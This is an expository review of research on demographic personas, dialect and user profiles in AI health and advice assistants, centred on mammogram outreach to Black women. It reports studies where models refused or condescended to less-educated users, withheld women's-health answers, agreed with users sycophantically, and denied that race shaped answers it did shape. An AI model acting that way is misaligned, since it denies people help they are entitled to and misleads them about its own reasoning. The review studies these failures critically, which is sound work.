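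People rated a model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. A shared personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent. So not every kind of similarity seems to increase trust.

None of these experiments compares shared opinions with shared race, so nobody can yet say which matters more. The evidence for opinions is more consistent. Shared opinions affected several ratings in a large experiment, whereas matching by race affected trust-related ratings in the therapy chatbot but not trust in the job interviews. The tasks were very different, though, and a debate draws attention to opinions. A better experiment would vary both, giving some Black users a Black persona that disagreed with them and others an assistant with no race that agreed. If the first group lost trust quickly, the persona's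 appeal would seem to depend mostly on users assuming that it shared their views.

Even if agreement is the more powerful cue, using it is dangerous. In a review of research on Black women and screening, Marcotte and colleagues found that some women avoid mammograms because they fear the radiation. An assistant that shared this fear might earn a woman's trust by confirming her reason to stay away. Eder and colleagues note that training on human feedback already encourages models to agree with users, whether or not they are right. The assistant could instead agree with her about what matters, such as that she deserves a clear answer about the risks, and still correct her about the facts.

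### From stated trust to behaviour

None of the trials of cancer screening characters followed participants to find out whether they got screened. Maxim and colleagues defend measuring intentions by citing research on bowel cancer screening in which about 70 percent of people with a strong intention completed it. Intentions therefore help predict screening but overstate how many people complete it.

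In the breast cancer trial, women who trusted the chatbot one point more were 16 percentage points more likely to say they were "very likely" to use it, after adjustment for factors such as age and comfort with chatbots. As a rough estimate, a 0.20-point gain in trust might then add about 3 such women per 100. If 70 percent of them followed through and none would otherwise have had a mammogram, about 2 more women per 100 would have one. The true number is probably smaller, since some would have had one anyway and the link between trust and intention may not be causal. Because a text message costs very little, even one extra mammogram per 100 women could be worthwhile if the persona did no harm.

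Ratings can also miss real effects, as the Oakland patients' satisfaction scores did. Langevin and colleagues cite research by Pratt and others in which people were more likely to change their behaviour after interacting with a computer character of their own ethnicity. The weak results for trust and intention therefore don't prove that a persona is useless.

Measuring behaviour is harder but possible. In a trial of 1,196 people from Raisa and colleagues' review, researchers recorded who completed bowel cancer screening. Individually tailored messages on a website led to no more stool tests than usual care, while telephone calls did better. Tailored messages are not personas, but the trial shows that a design that seems more personal can fail to change what people do. A clinic could run a similar test by randomly assigning women due for a mammogram to an assistant with or without a persona,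 then checking its appointment records.

### Trust that the advice has not earned

The extra trust users place in an assistant with a persona is justified only if the persona improves its advice. Otherwise, that trust makes users more likely to follow mistakes as well as good advice. In an invented example, 1,000 users each ask one question. They can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they follow both equally often. The default assistant answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of users follow its answer. A persona raises that share to 70 percent and either leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it to 85 percent.

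| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 540 | 60 |
| Persona, same accuracy | 630 | 70 |
| Persona, lower accuracy | 595 | 105 |

With the same accuracy, 90 more people follow right advice and 10 more follow wrong advice, which is worthwhile unless the mistakes are very serious. With lower accuracy, 55 more follow right advice and 45 more follow wrong advice. That might be acceptable for reminders about routine appointments, where a mistake leads to a wasted phone call, but not if the wrong advice is to ignore a lump.

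The screening trials can't show which of these outcomes is more likely, because their characters read from scripts that experts had checked or helped to write. To detect unearned trust, an experiment has to include some wrong answers and measure how often users accept them. A good persona would lead users to accept more of the right answers without accepting more of the wrong ones. For safety, the questions should be about imaginary patients, and the researchers should correct every error at the end.

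Mistrust of a health assistant is sometimes justified, too. The women in the focus groups worried about privacy and about the character's knowledge, and giving the character a friendly Black face doesn't resolve either concern. One of them asked who had made the app, which would help her decide how far to trust it. An assistant can answer truthfully by naming the clinic that runs it, the community organization that helped write it and the people who can read her messages.

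## Whether users want an assistant that speaks their dialect

A developer who wants a Black woman persona to sound convincing might have it write in African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak. The dialect would signal the persona's supposed identity in every sentence, while a name or picture presents it only once.

AAE is a sociolect with its own grammar. For example, "She be working late" means she regularly works late. Queer slang is closer to standard English and consists mostly of words and phrases, such as "throwing shade". Many come from drag performers or AAE. People often learn AAE from their families as children, whereas they usually pick up queer slang later.

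There were good reasons to expect that matching a user's speech would build rapport. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, describe accommodation theory, which says that people shift their speech towards a listener's to win approval. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) reports that in early studies of talking software, users judged software to be more expert when it shared their linguistic background, even when it performed identically. But accommodation theory also says that speakers usually shift towards the variety with higher status. An assistant that switches from standard English to AAE does the opposite, which a user could find friendly or condescending.

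### Two videos and two assistants

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely more on an assistant that uses their sociolect. The participants were 498 Black Americans who speak AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use queer slang. Each person watched two short videos, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick, and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. One simulated assistant offered suggestions in standard English for one video, and a second offered them in the participant's sociolect for the other video.

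GPT-4 wrote the sociolect suggestions in advance, and participants saw only the beginning of each one. The standard English assistant began "Of course, I think it's", while the AAE assistant began "Fa sho, I feel like it's". A typical opening in queer slang was "Yasss queen! I believe it's". Participants then chose between using the assistant's response and working out the answer themselves, which gave a direct measure of reliance. Because they never saw an answer, its plausibility couldn't affect their choice, but the study can't show whether a sociolect makes people accept more wrong answers.

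The statistics cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who said that one assistant "definitely" used their sociolect and the other did "not at all".

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions in standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Accepted suggestions in their sociolect | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (d = 0.12) | No significant difference |
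| Trust | Higher with standard English (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Higher with AAE (d = 0.22) | Higher with slang (d = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher with slang (d = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard English assistant | 70% | 50% |

Basoah and colleagues had expected the sociolect to do better on all of these measures. It did so only among queer slang speakers, and only on social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone warm and sociable.

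### What effects of this size mean

For AAE speakers, the difference in reliance is about a third of a suggestion per person, or 35 in every 1,000 suggestions. Based on a rough calculation from the published p-value of 0.03, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 7 percentage points. The result would also no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes. The evidence that AAE reduces reliance is therefore weak, but it shows no sign of the increase a developer would hope for.

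The effects on trust, satisfaction and frustration have stronger statistical support but are still small. The effect on trust was d = 0.19, which means the average trust rating for the standard English assistant was higher than about 58 percent of the ratings for the AAE assistant. The two sets of ratings overlap by more than 90 percent.

The clearest finding is that 70 percent of AAE speakers chose the standard English assistant. The paper's d of 0.44 expresses the same result, as the distance from an even split (0.20) divided by the standard deviation of the choice when each answer counts as 0 or 1 (0.46). A forced choice can produce a lopsided result even when people see only a slight difference between the options. This may be why so many preferred the standard English assistant while accepting almost as many suggestions from the other one.

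Queer slang speakers clearly differed from AAE speakers in their preferences, but perhaps not in their reliance. They accepted 2.5 points fewer suggestions in slang, compared with 3.5 points fewer for AAE speakers in AAE, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their comments were divided. One person wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", while another expected constant slang from an AI to become annoying. They found the slang assistant more humanlike but also more frustrating to use, so a developer can't assume that users will prefer a livelier character.

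### Stronger dialect in text and speech

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) varied how much African American English (AAE) a chatbot used in written dialogues, where it played a role such as a doctor, teacher, receptionist or friend. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve AAE speakers at a university rated versions of 95 dialogues on qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The ratings fell as the dialect grew stronger, and the AAE chatbots often did worse than the standard English one. The evaluators also disagreed with each other, partly because they began with different attitudes to such chatbots.

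Some of the decline may come from how the researchers asked for the dialect. The instruction for heavy AAE described speech that people unfamiliar with AAE would find hard to understand. The rewriting could also change more than the dialect. In one dialogue, a woman is looking for her husband at a motel, and the original chatbot says, "Let me check. What's his name?" The AAE version begins, "Baby girl, lemme run through these bookings one mo' time." A guest might dislike a receptionist calling her "baby girl" in any dialect. The instructions also specified a middle-aged woman, but the chatbots tended to sound like young men. The models may have learned much of their AAE from social media, where many writers are young.

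The results changed when Finch and colleagues turned the text into speech. Eight evaluators compared chatbots that had an African American woman's voice with one that had a standard American voice. They gave the best ratings to the African American voice with standard English wording, and light AAE also did well in that voice. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but spelling may explain the difference. A voice can have an accent without odd spellings, while a text chatbot has to show it through spellings such as "mo'", and the heavy versions averaged more than three such changes per turn.

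IBM researchers had already tried to build a synthetic voice that would read standard English and sound African American. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* describes how 17 African American IT workers helped choose the voice actor. The workers worried about stereotypes, and one said, "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation."

When the researchers played the finished voice to people across the United States, listeners judged it White 62 percent of the time and Black 27 percent. Listeners judged a comparison voice based on a White woman to be White 85 percent of the time. But African American IT workers recognized the new voice as Black, and they suspected that other listeners did not expect an educated, professional voice to belong to a Black person.

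Prejudice may explain some of this result, but the technology could also have contributed. The developers trained the system on 5.5 hours of the actor's speech and 60 hours from four speakers who were not African American, which may have weakened her accent. Recognition also varied between sentences, and for one of the ten samples, 84 percent of listeners said the speaker was Black. The researchers asked listeners whose voice they heard, not whether they wanted an assistant to use it, so the study shows only that a voice can seem Black to Black listeners without any AAE grammar.

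### Why AAE speakers might prefer standard English

Poor imitation is the simplest explanation. One suggestion in the video study began "Fa sho, it's gon' be likely it's", which would sound odd from anyone. Before the experiment, Basoah and colleagues had kept only phrases that at least four out of five people identified as AAE. But these people came from all backgrounds, and they could have identified a parody as AAE too.

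The AAE translation also made the assistant sound less confident by changing "I'm fairly certain" to "kinda certain", whereas the queer slang versions changed the greeting but kept the expression of confidence. AAE speakers may have trusted their assistant less partly because it seemed less sure, which could also account for some of the difference between the two groups.

Models can write more convincing AAE than this. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans judged continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For the interviews, GPT-4o mini scored 1.01 for sounding like a Black American, compared with 0.39 for the speakers themselves. On average, the judges disagreed that the texts mocked Black speech, except for Llama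 3's tweets, which scored 0.14.

A score above that of real speakers is a warning sign, though. GPT-4o mini also scored 1.18 for containing features of AAE, compared with 0.18 for the speakers, so it may have exaggerated the dialect as personas exaggerate other traits of a group. One judge strongly agreed that a text by the model Mixtral was mocking. The text spelled "was" as "wuz", which is how most Americans pronounce it. The models also had examples of AAE and a real person's words to continue, which an assistant answering a question about mammograms would usually lack.

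People may also like AAE but find it out of place in an assistant. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations in which a model might use AAE. The participants mostly wanted standard English or an option to switch, and they preferred standard English more strongly in formal settings such as email. They were more open to AAE in casual settings, and more willing to let the model adapt automatically when it was completing a text message.

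This preference isn't unique to AAE speakers. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared two replies in their own dialect, one in a milder style meant for assistants and one in the style of a user. They favoured the milder reply in 99 percent of comparisons for Irish English and 53 percent for Indian English, and one comment called the user's style "too colloquial". People may expect an assistant to sound like someone at work. That expectation can't fully explain the video study, however, because queer slang speakers answered the same kind of questions and were evenly divided.

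Another possibility is that AAE speakers have learned to associate standard English with competence. Schools and employers have long penalized AAE, and one participant in the video study wrote that the AAE assistant seemed not to know "how to speak proper English". *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* cites research in which listeners considered Black accents friendlier and funnier but less competent. People may judge queer slang less harshly because it mostly adds words to standard grammar. If this association is the cause, a developer whose assistant always uses standard English gives users what they ask for but also helps sustain the prejudice. Developers could at least let users choose, as many in the survey wanted.

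Finally, users may object to AAE only when it comes from a company's software, which has no claim to a way of talking that belongs to Black communities. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Basoah and colleagues consider this a possible reason for their results, but the comments they collected give it limited support. They classified only 1.4 percent of AAE speakers' comments as calling the AAE assistant disrespectful, while 15.6 percent praised the standard English one as easy to understand and 11.6 percent liked its formality. Complaints of disrespect were more common among queer slang speakers (5.3 percent), who had no overall preference.

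The spoken chatbots are also evidence against this objection being the main cause. Giving a chatbot a Black voice presents it as Black at least as strongly as respelling a few words does, yet the evaluators liked the voice. Clumsy wording and an unsuitable setting are the best-supported explanations so far. Prestige is hard to separate from setting because people learn to use standard English on formal occasions.

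### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would give AAE speakers the same advice, with the same degree of confidence, in standard English, AAE written by a model, or AAE written by Black health workers. Participants would know whether the messages came from an AI assistant or a Black health worker. Some conversations would be about a medical test and others about weekend plans. Before starting, participants would say how correct they consider AAE. Each explanation predicts that the preference for standard English would shrink in a different condition.

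| Explanation | The preference should shrink when |
|---|---|
| Poor imitation | Black writers, not a model, write the AAE |
| Wrong setting | The conversation is casual |
| Prestige of standard English | The participant considers AAE equally correct |
| Objection to the speaker | A Black person sends the message |

Several of these could be true together. For instance, users might accept AAE from an AI only if Black writers had written it and the conversation was casual. The experiment would have to be large, because reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes about 400 people in each of the two groups being compared. It should also include complete answers, some of them wrong, to check for unearned trust.

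### Understanding a dialect without speaking it

A user who prefers replies in standard English may still write in AAE, so the assistant has to understand it. Suppose the 42-year-old woman types, "My left breast be hurting." In AAE, "be" here means that the pain keeps coming back, whereas "My left breast hurting" would mean that it hurts now. An assistant that read both as typos for "is hurting" could miss the difference. It can ask how often the pain returns and tell her to have it examined without using AAE itself.

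Software has often failed to understand users' dialects. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found speech recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google had an error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. They also cite research on older Black adults who had trouble with voice assistants and became more reluctant to use them for health information. Newer systems may make fewer errors, but the problem also occurs in text. In a case study of typed shopping questions, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that a chatbot's results varied significantly with the dialect of the question.

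Current models rarely answer in AAE unless someone asks them to. Kou and colleagues measured this by writing the same requests in standard English and in several other varieties, then comparing the replies:

convergence = (R_dialect − R_standard) / (U_dialect − U_standard)

U is the number of dialect features in the user's message divided by the number of places where one could occur, and R is the same ratio for the reply. The subscripts show which version of the request the user sent. If dialect features fill 50 percent of the possible places in the AAE requests, 5 percent in the replies to them, and none in the standard English requests or their replies, convergence is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. A value of 1 would mean the replies differ between the two versions as much as the requests do.

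In five commercial chatbots, convergence was at most 0.009 for AAE but between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling. Lack of ability doesn't explain the low AAE figure, since one open model, OLMo 2 7B, used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in authentic texts when the researchers asked it to reply in the user's variety. But training seems to treat varieties differently. In all ten families of open models the researchers examined, training on preferred answers favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The researchers warn that this compares spelling with grammar and slang, so prestige may not be the reason for the difference.

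Training a model to match its users' dialect can make it overuse that dialect. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model to prefer replies in AAE or Singlish, it also began using dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. Its Singlish replies contained about 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages. A more careful training method largely fixed both faults, but the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English. A developer who offers a choice of dialect would need to fix that too, because users have little control if they can't fully turn AAE off.

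Developers can test understanding separately by sending an assistant the same message in AAE and in standard English and checking that the medical advice is equally good. AAE speakers should write or at least check these messages. Kou and colleagues generated their message pairs with fixed rules and acknowledge that real users' writing may give different results.

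## Fitting help to users without giving the assistant an identity

An assistant can understand AAE without speaking it. It might likewise understand what Black women face when they try to get a mammogram, without claiming to be a Black woman. This is cultural competence, which means knowing the circumstances, norms and needs of a user's community and using that knowledge to help the user well.

### Surface and deep tailoring

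Researchers in health communication distinguish two ways of fitting a message to a community. Surface tailoring changes what people notice first, such as the faces, names and language in a leaflet. Deep tailoring addresses the circumstances, beliefs and barriers that influence what people do about their health. For example, adding photographs of Black women to a standard leaflet is surface tailoring, while explaining how to get a mammogram without losing a day's pay is deep tailoring, even on a page with no pictures.

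A demographic persona is mainly surface tailoring, since it gives the assistant a name, a face or a way of talking that suggests the user's group. The label may also lead the model to mention real barriers, but the developer has little control over which ones, and the model may produce clichés instead. The control version in the breast cancer screening trial showed that deep content doesn't depend on a persona.

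The same portrait can be used for a whole group, but the barriers people face differ even within that group. One 42-year-old Black woman may be unable to leave work, while another may distrust the hospital. To tailor its advice to such barriers, an assistant needs information about the user or her community. A developer could put the user's demographic group in the prompt, let the assistant learn from her earlier choices, or ask members of her community which problems are most common.

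### What a model does with a user profile

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested how seven models respond to information about a user's race. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others hinted at it through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities, and the rest gave no sign of race. The researchers looked up the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group.

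When users stated that they were Black, Hispanic or Asian, the models recommended places with many more people of that group. This can be helpful, since a student who mentions being Black may want to hear about historically Black colleges. But details that only hinted at race had a similar, smaller effect. Dialect had little effect.

The models also gave different reasons to different groups. When users stated their race, the models told Asian users more about science and engineering programmes and Black users more about agricultural ones. The models inferred these interests from the racial label, since the users had not expressed them. The result still looks like deep tailoring because it concerns what the user wants from a university.

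Asking the model whether race influenced its answer is a poor check. The neighbourhoods that GPT-4o recommended to Black users were on average 36 percent Black when the model acknowledged the influence of race, and 16 percent Black when it denied any influence. The average was 12 percent when the request contained no sign of race, so the recommendations shifted even when the model denied any influence, though by much less.

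White users got almost the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the models' default recommendations already resembled those for White users. Leaving race out of the prompt removes some stereotypes but doesn't make the assistant neutral. A Black user may have to explain more about herself to get advice that fits her as well. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists this extra effort among the risks of personalized models.

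A profile can also narrow the range of recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues found that the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama would keep recommending the same few neighbourhoods to Black users with different budgets and tastes.

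### Worse answers for some users

A profile may reveal a user's education or first language as well as her race. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and the 2024 version of Claude Opus all answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly for less educated users than without a biography. The drop was largest for less educated users who were also non-native speakers of English.

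Claude Opus refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it said that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Researchers who read the refusals found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users. The model also withheld answers about anatomy and women's health from some less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for other users. A woman asking about mammograms could miss medical information without knowing that others receive it.

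These biographies were exaggerated, partly because a language model wrote most of them, so the effect on real users may be smaller. The other two models refused barely more often than usual. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught models to avoid misleading people who seem unlikely to spot a mistake, which would mean that caution meant to protect these users ended up hurting them.

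A newer model shows a weaker pattern of the same kind. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 1,055 programming problems for developers of different nationalities, genders and levels of experience. The model solved 67.6 percent without a profile, and each of the 18 profiles lowered that score by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. According to the published scores, the average drop was 1.1 points for senior developers and 2.2 for junior ones, who may want simpler explanations but still need programs that work.

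Only one profile, a junior non-binary developer from India, had a statistically significant drop in score after correction for the number of tests. All 18 profiles scored lower, but this is less striking because the researchers compared them all with the same single run. If that run scored high by chance, every profile would look worse.

The second model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored higher with every profile, averaging 41.2 percent correct compared with 36.7 percent without one. But most of this gain seems to come from finishing more answers. The model left 275 answers unfinished without a profile and about 203 with one, and the percentages appear to count unfinished answers as wrong. Among finished answers, about 50 percent were correct without a profile and 51 percent with one.

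The profiles had a much clearer effect on style. About 65 percent of Gemini's replies contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste", a superficial change in a task where culture is irrelevant. GPT-OSS-120B almost never added such greetings, but it mentioned nationality in 70 percent of its reasoning and only 17 percent of its replies. A developer who checked only the replies would underestimate how often the model's reasoning mentioned the profile.

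### The same identity, signalled differently

Two large studies from January 2026 examined whether it matters how a model learns the user's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signaled identity through names, AAE, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested names, labels and conversations on seven models, with tasks ranging from medical claims to moral disputes. Both studies mostly used questions whose answers should not depend on the user's identity, so they measured unwanted changes in the answers rather than the benefits of a profile.

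Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between genders, races and age groups in 24 comparisons. Different ways of signalling the same identities led to very different conclusions.

| Where the model found the identity | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| A name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| A real person's earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| A label in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

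The models might seem nearly free of bias if tested only with names, but testing only with explicit labels would show bias almost everywhere. With so many responses, even small differences can be statistically significant, but some were large. For example, the models advised users explicitly labeled as older to see a doctor over 10 percentage points more often on average.

The choice of cue can even reverse which group appears to be favoured. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues tested, the results clearly favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another. If the direction found with most cues is correct, a study that used only one cue would get the direction wrong 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

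Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues found an average of about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. The results probably differ mainly because the studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, and a question about severe chest pain will get the same answer under almost any cue, which raises the correlation. Tonneau and colleagues compared how far each cue changed the answers from those given without a cue.

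By that measure, Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98. Most of the change therefore came from adding any name or conversation, whichever race it suggested. Comparing a Black name with no name could make this general effect look racial.

The cues also change the prompt in different ways. An earlier conversation makes it longer, while AAE changes the grammar of the request itself. OLMo 2 7B never identified users as Black from AAE when the researchers asked it to guess their race, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. The model was apparently responding to the wording, which removing race from a stored profile wouldn't prevent, so a developer also has to test the same question in different dialects.

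### The cost of a wrong guess

Many users will never state their race, so an assistant that relies on profiles might try to guess it. Current models guess poorly. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognized about 99 percent of Black users from explicit labels, but only 10 percent from African American English and less than 2 percent from earlier conversations. It recognized 9 to 36 percent from names, depending on the list, even though the researchers had chosen names strongly associated with race.

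Suppose 130 of an assistant's 1,000 users are Black, and it identifies 36 percent of them as Black from their names. Suppose it also wrongly identifies 2 percent of the other users as Black, a figure invented for this example.

| | Guessed Black | Not guessed Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black users | 47 | 83 |
| Other users | 17 | 853 |

The assistant would miss 83 of the 130 Black users, and more than a quarter of its "Black" guesses would be wrong. The errors would also depend on users' names. Black women with names such as Melissa or Joan would rarely get the tailored help, while those with names the model associates with Black people would get it more often.

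How much a wrong guess about a user's identity matters depends on how the assistant uses it. A sentence about Black women's higher risk of dying from breast cancer may merely puzzle a White woman. Advice based on stereotypes could lead someone to choose the wrong university. Kirk and colleagues also object to the guessing itself because it categorizes people without their consent.

An automatically matched persona would have all these errors and make them more visible. The 17 users in the example would meet an assistant that says "we" about a group they don't belong to, and the 83 Black users who were missed might meet a persona of another race. Even a correct guess can do harm. If an assistant inferred that a teenager was gay and began presenting itself as a gay man, a parent looking at the screen could learn something the teenager had not told anyone.

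Asking users which group they belong to avoids most of these problems, if the question has a clear purpose. For example, an assistant discussing breast cancer risk can explain that death rates differ between groups and let the user decide whether to say which group she belongs to.

### Learning from a person's own judgments

A user's past judgments show what she thinks, so they could be a better guide than a label stating which group she belongs to, especially since personas often fail to reproduce a group's judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of information using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The tasks included judging whether comments were offensive and whether a chatbot conversation was safe.

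The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person would give a text. One version received only the text, and another also received the rater's race, age, gender and education. A third received the text and a number identifying the rater, so the model could learn that person's habits from their other ratings. The demographic details improved predictions somewhat, but the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the number made no substantial difference.

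Even the small benefit of the demographic details was misleading, because it came mostly from raters whose combination of details was unique in the data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The details gave no consistent benefit for raters who shared their description with many others.

When the model had to predict ratings by people who were not in its training data, neither the demographic details nor the number helped noticeably. A new user's race, age, gender and education would therefore be of little help to an assistant, at least in judgments like these. The assistant needs some evidence of how that user judges things.

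That evidence doesn't have to remain hidden inside a model. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A value profile might mention a high tolerance for offensive language, for example. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information helped:

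usable information = average log₂(probability with the information / probability without it)

Both probabilities are those the model gives to the rating the person actually chose. An invented example shows how this works for one rating.

| Information about the person | Probability of her actual rating | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Demographic details | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Value profile | 0.65 | 0.38 |
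| Her past ratings | 0.70 | 0.49 |

In this example, the value profile keeps 0.38/0.49, or about 78 percent, of the information in the past ratings. In the four large datasets that Sorensen and colleagues studied, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent. Demographic details generally added little. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where the details included political affiliation and predicted answers better than the value profiles did.

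The researchers also sorted people into groups with similar values. For ratings of toxic chatbot conversations, two groups were enough to keep 60 percent of the usable information, and they differed mainly in their sensitivity to toxicity. With four groups, each had a similar demographic mix, so someone who knew only that a user is a Black woman could infer little about which group she belongs to.

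This could help an assistant advise the 42-year-old woman who finds the clinic's message rude. If she has often preferred blunt replies, the assistant could suggest a short answer instead of a formal complaint. A written profile also lets her read and correct what the assistant has inferred. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that people may not want their values exposed. Letting her write the description would reduce both problems.

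These two experiments predicted ratings and did not test whether users got better advice. Learning from a user's preferences can also go too far. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalized models may strengthen confirmation bias. For example, an assistant might stop mentioning mammograms to a woman who fears the radiation. Her preferences should influence the assistant's tone and the order of topics, but the screening advice should come from a guideline.

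### Writing with the community

A clinic's chatbot may talk to a woman only once, so it has little chance to learn her preferences. It can still use what other people in her community have told its designers. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, by Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025), describes this approach for a sexual health chatbot for ethnic minorities in the UK. The planned chatbot would ask about a user's health and behaviour, estimate the risk of infection and recommend a test if necessary.

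The researchers surveyed 1,287 people, about 16 percent of them White British. They also interviewed 41 of the participants, who tried an existing sexual health chatbot called Pat. A panel of six people from minority ethnic groups met seven times, discussed the analysis and helped refine the design. About half of the survey participants said they would be likely to use a health chatbot, and most were comfortable sharing sensitive information with one. The researchers concluded that anonymity was essential.

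This creates a difficulty for user profiles, because deep tailoring requires personal information that people may share only if nobody can trace it back to them. The chatbot could resolve this by asking for what it needs, such as symptoms or recent partners, and deleting the answers after the conversation. It wouldn't need to store the user's name or guess their ethnicity. The questions may also do some good, since Nadarzynski and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which asking people about their health had a small effect on their behaviour.

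The study shows that many people would accept such a chatbot, but it didn't measure whether they took more tests. The participants were also fairly young and well educated, since 60 percent were in their twenties and 64 percent had a degree. The researchers didn't compare the design with one made without community members, so the benefit of involving them hasn't been shown. A panel of six may also overlook objections, as happened with "Dr. Ebony".

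The same approach could help LGBTQ+ users. Nadarzynski and colleagues note that embarrassment or shame can stop people from ethnic minorities from telling a clinician their sexual orientation, and the clinician may then not offer an HIV test. About 14 percent of the survey participants who answered the question said they did not exclusively prefer partners of the opposite gender. A chatbot that asks every user about their partners' gender can give a gay man the right information about testing and preventive medication without singling him out. A gay persona might make him feel more at ease, but it wouldn't provide the information or the anonymity.

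The survey had only 13 non-binary participants, too few to show what they need as a group. The study by Weeber and colleagues suggests caution about giving a model their gender as a permanent label. The models were more likely to advise non-binary users than male or female users to see a doctor. They could also be more than 5 percentage points less accurate for non-binary users than for men when judging medical claims.

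A feature that users can switch on would limit such effects. Someone looking for a doctor might turn on a filter for clinics experienced in treating trans patients, then turn it off afterwards. The filter would change only the list of clinics, whereas a label in the prompt could also affect advice about a salary or a headache. Other features could provide information about health risks in a particular community, or let the user choose simpler language.

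These features should be off until the user turns them on. Kantharuban and colleagues criticize ChatGPT's memory feature because users had to opt out of it and could see which identity details it had saved only by searching through the memory. A persona could also be an option, but people who prefer plain text, as many did in the user-choice study, shouldn't have to accept a character to get information about their community.

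### One request under three instructions

Suppose the 42-year-old woman writes that she has never had a mammogram, worries about the radiation and can't take time off work. The table shows three instructions a developer could give the model, with an invented reply to her under each.

| Instruction | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| **Persona:** You are a Black woman. | "We carry so much already. I was nervous about my first one too, but please book yours." |
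| **User profile:** The user is a Black woman of 42. | "Screening usually starts at 40. Black women are more likely to die of breast cancer, so I'd book soon." |
| **Community-written guidance:** Answer fears about radiation before suggesting an appointment. Mention the Saturday clinic. Ask about family history and explain how results arrive. | "The dose is small, about what you get from natural sources in two months. The clinic also opens on Saturdays. Has anyone in your family had breast cancer?" |

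With the persona, the assistant expresses solidarity, which might encourage her to continue the conversation, but it also invents a mammogram and leaves her questions unanswered. With the profile, it adds a relevant fact about her risk, although mentioning death first could frighten a woman who is already anxious. With the guidance, it addresses both of her reasons for staying away. This answer would work equally well for a White woman with the same worries, and the assistant doesn't have to know the user's race to give it.

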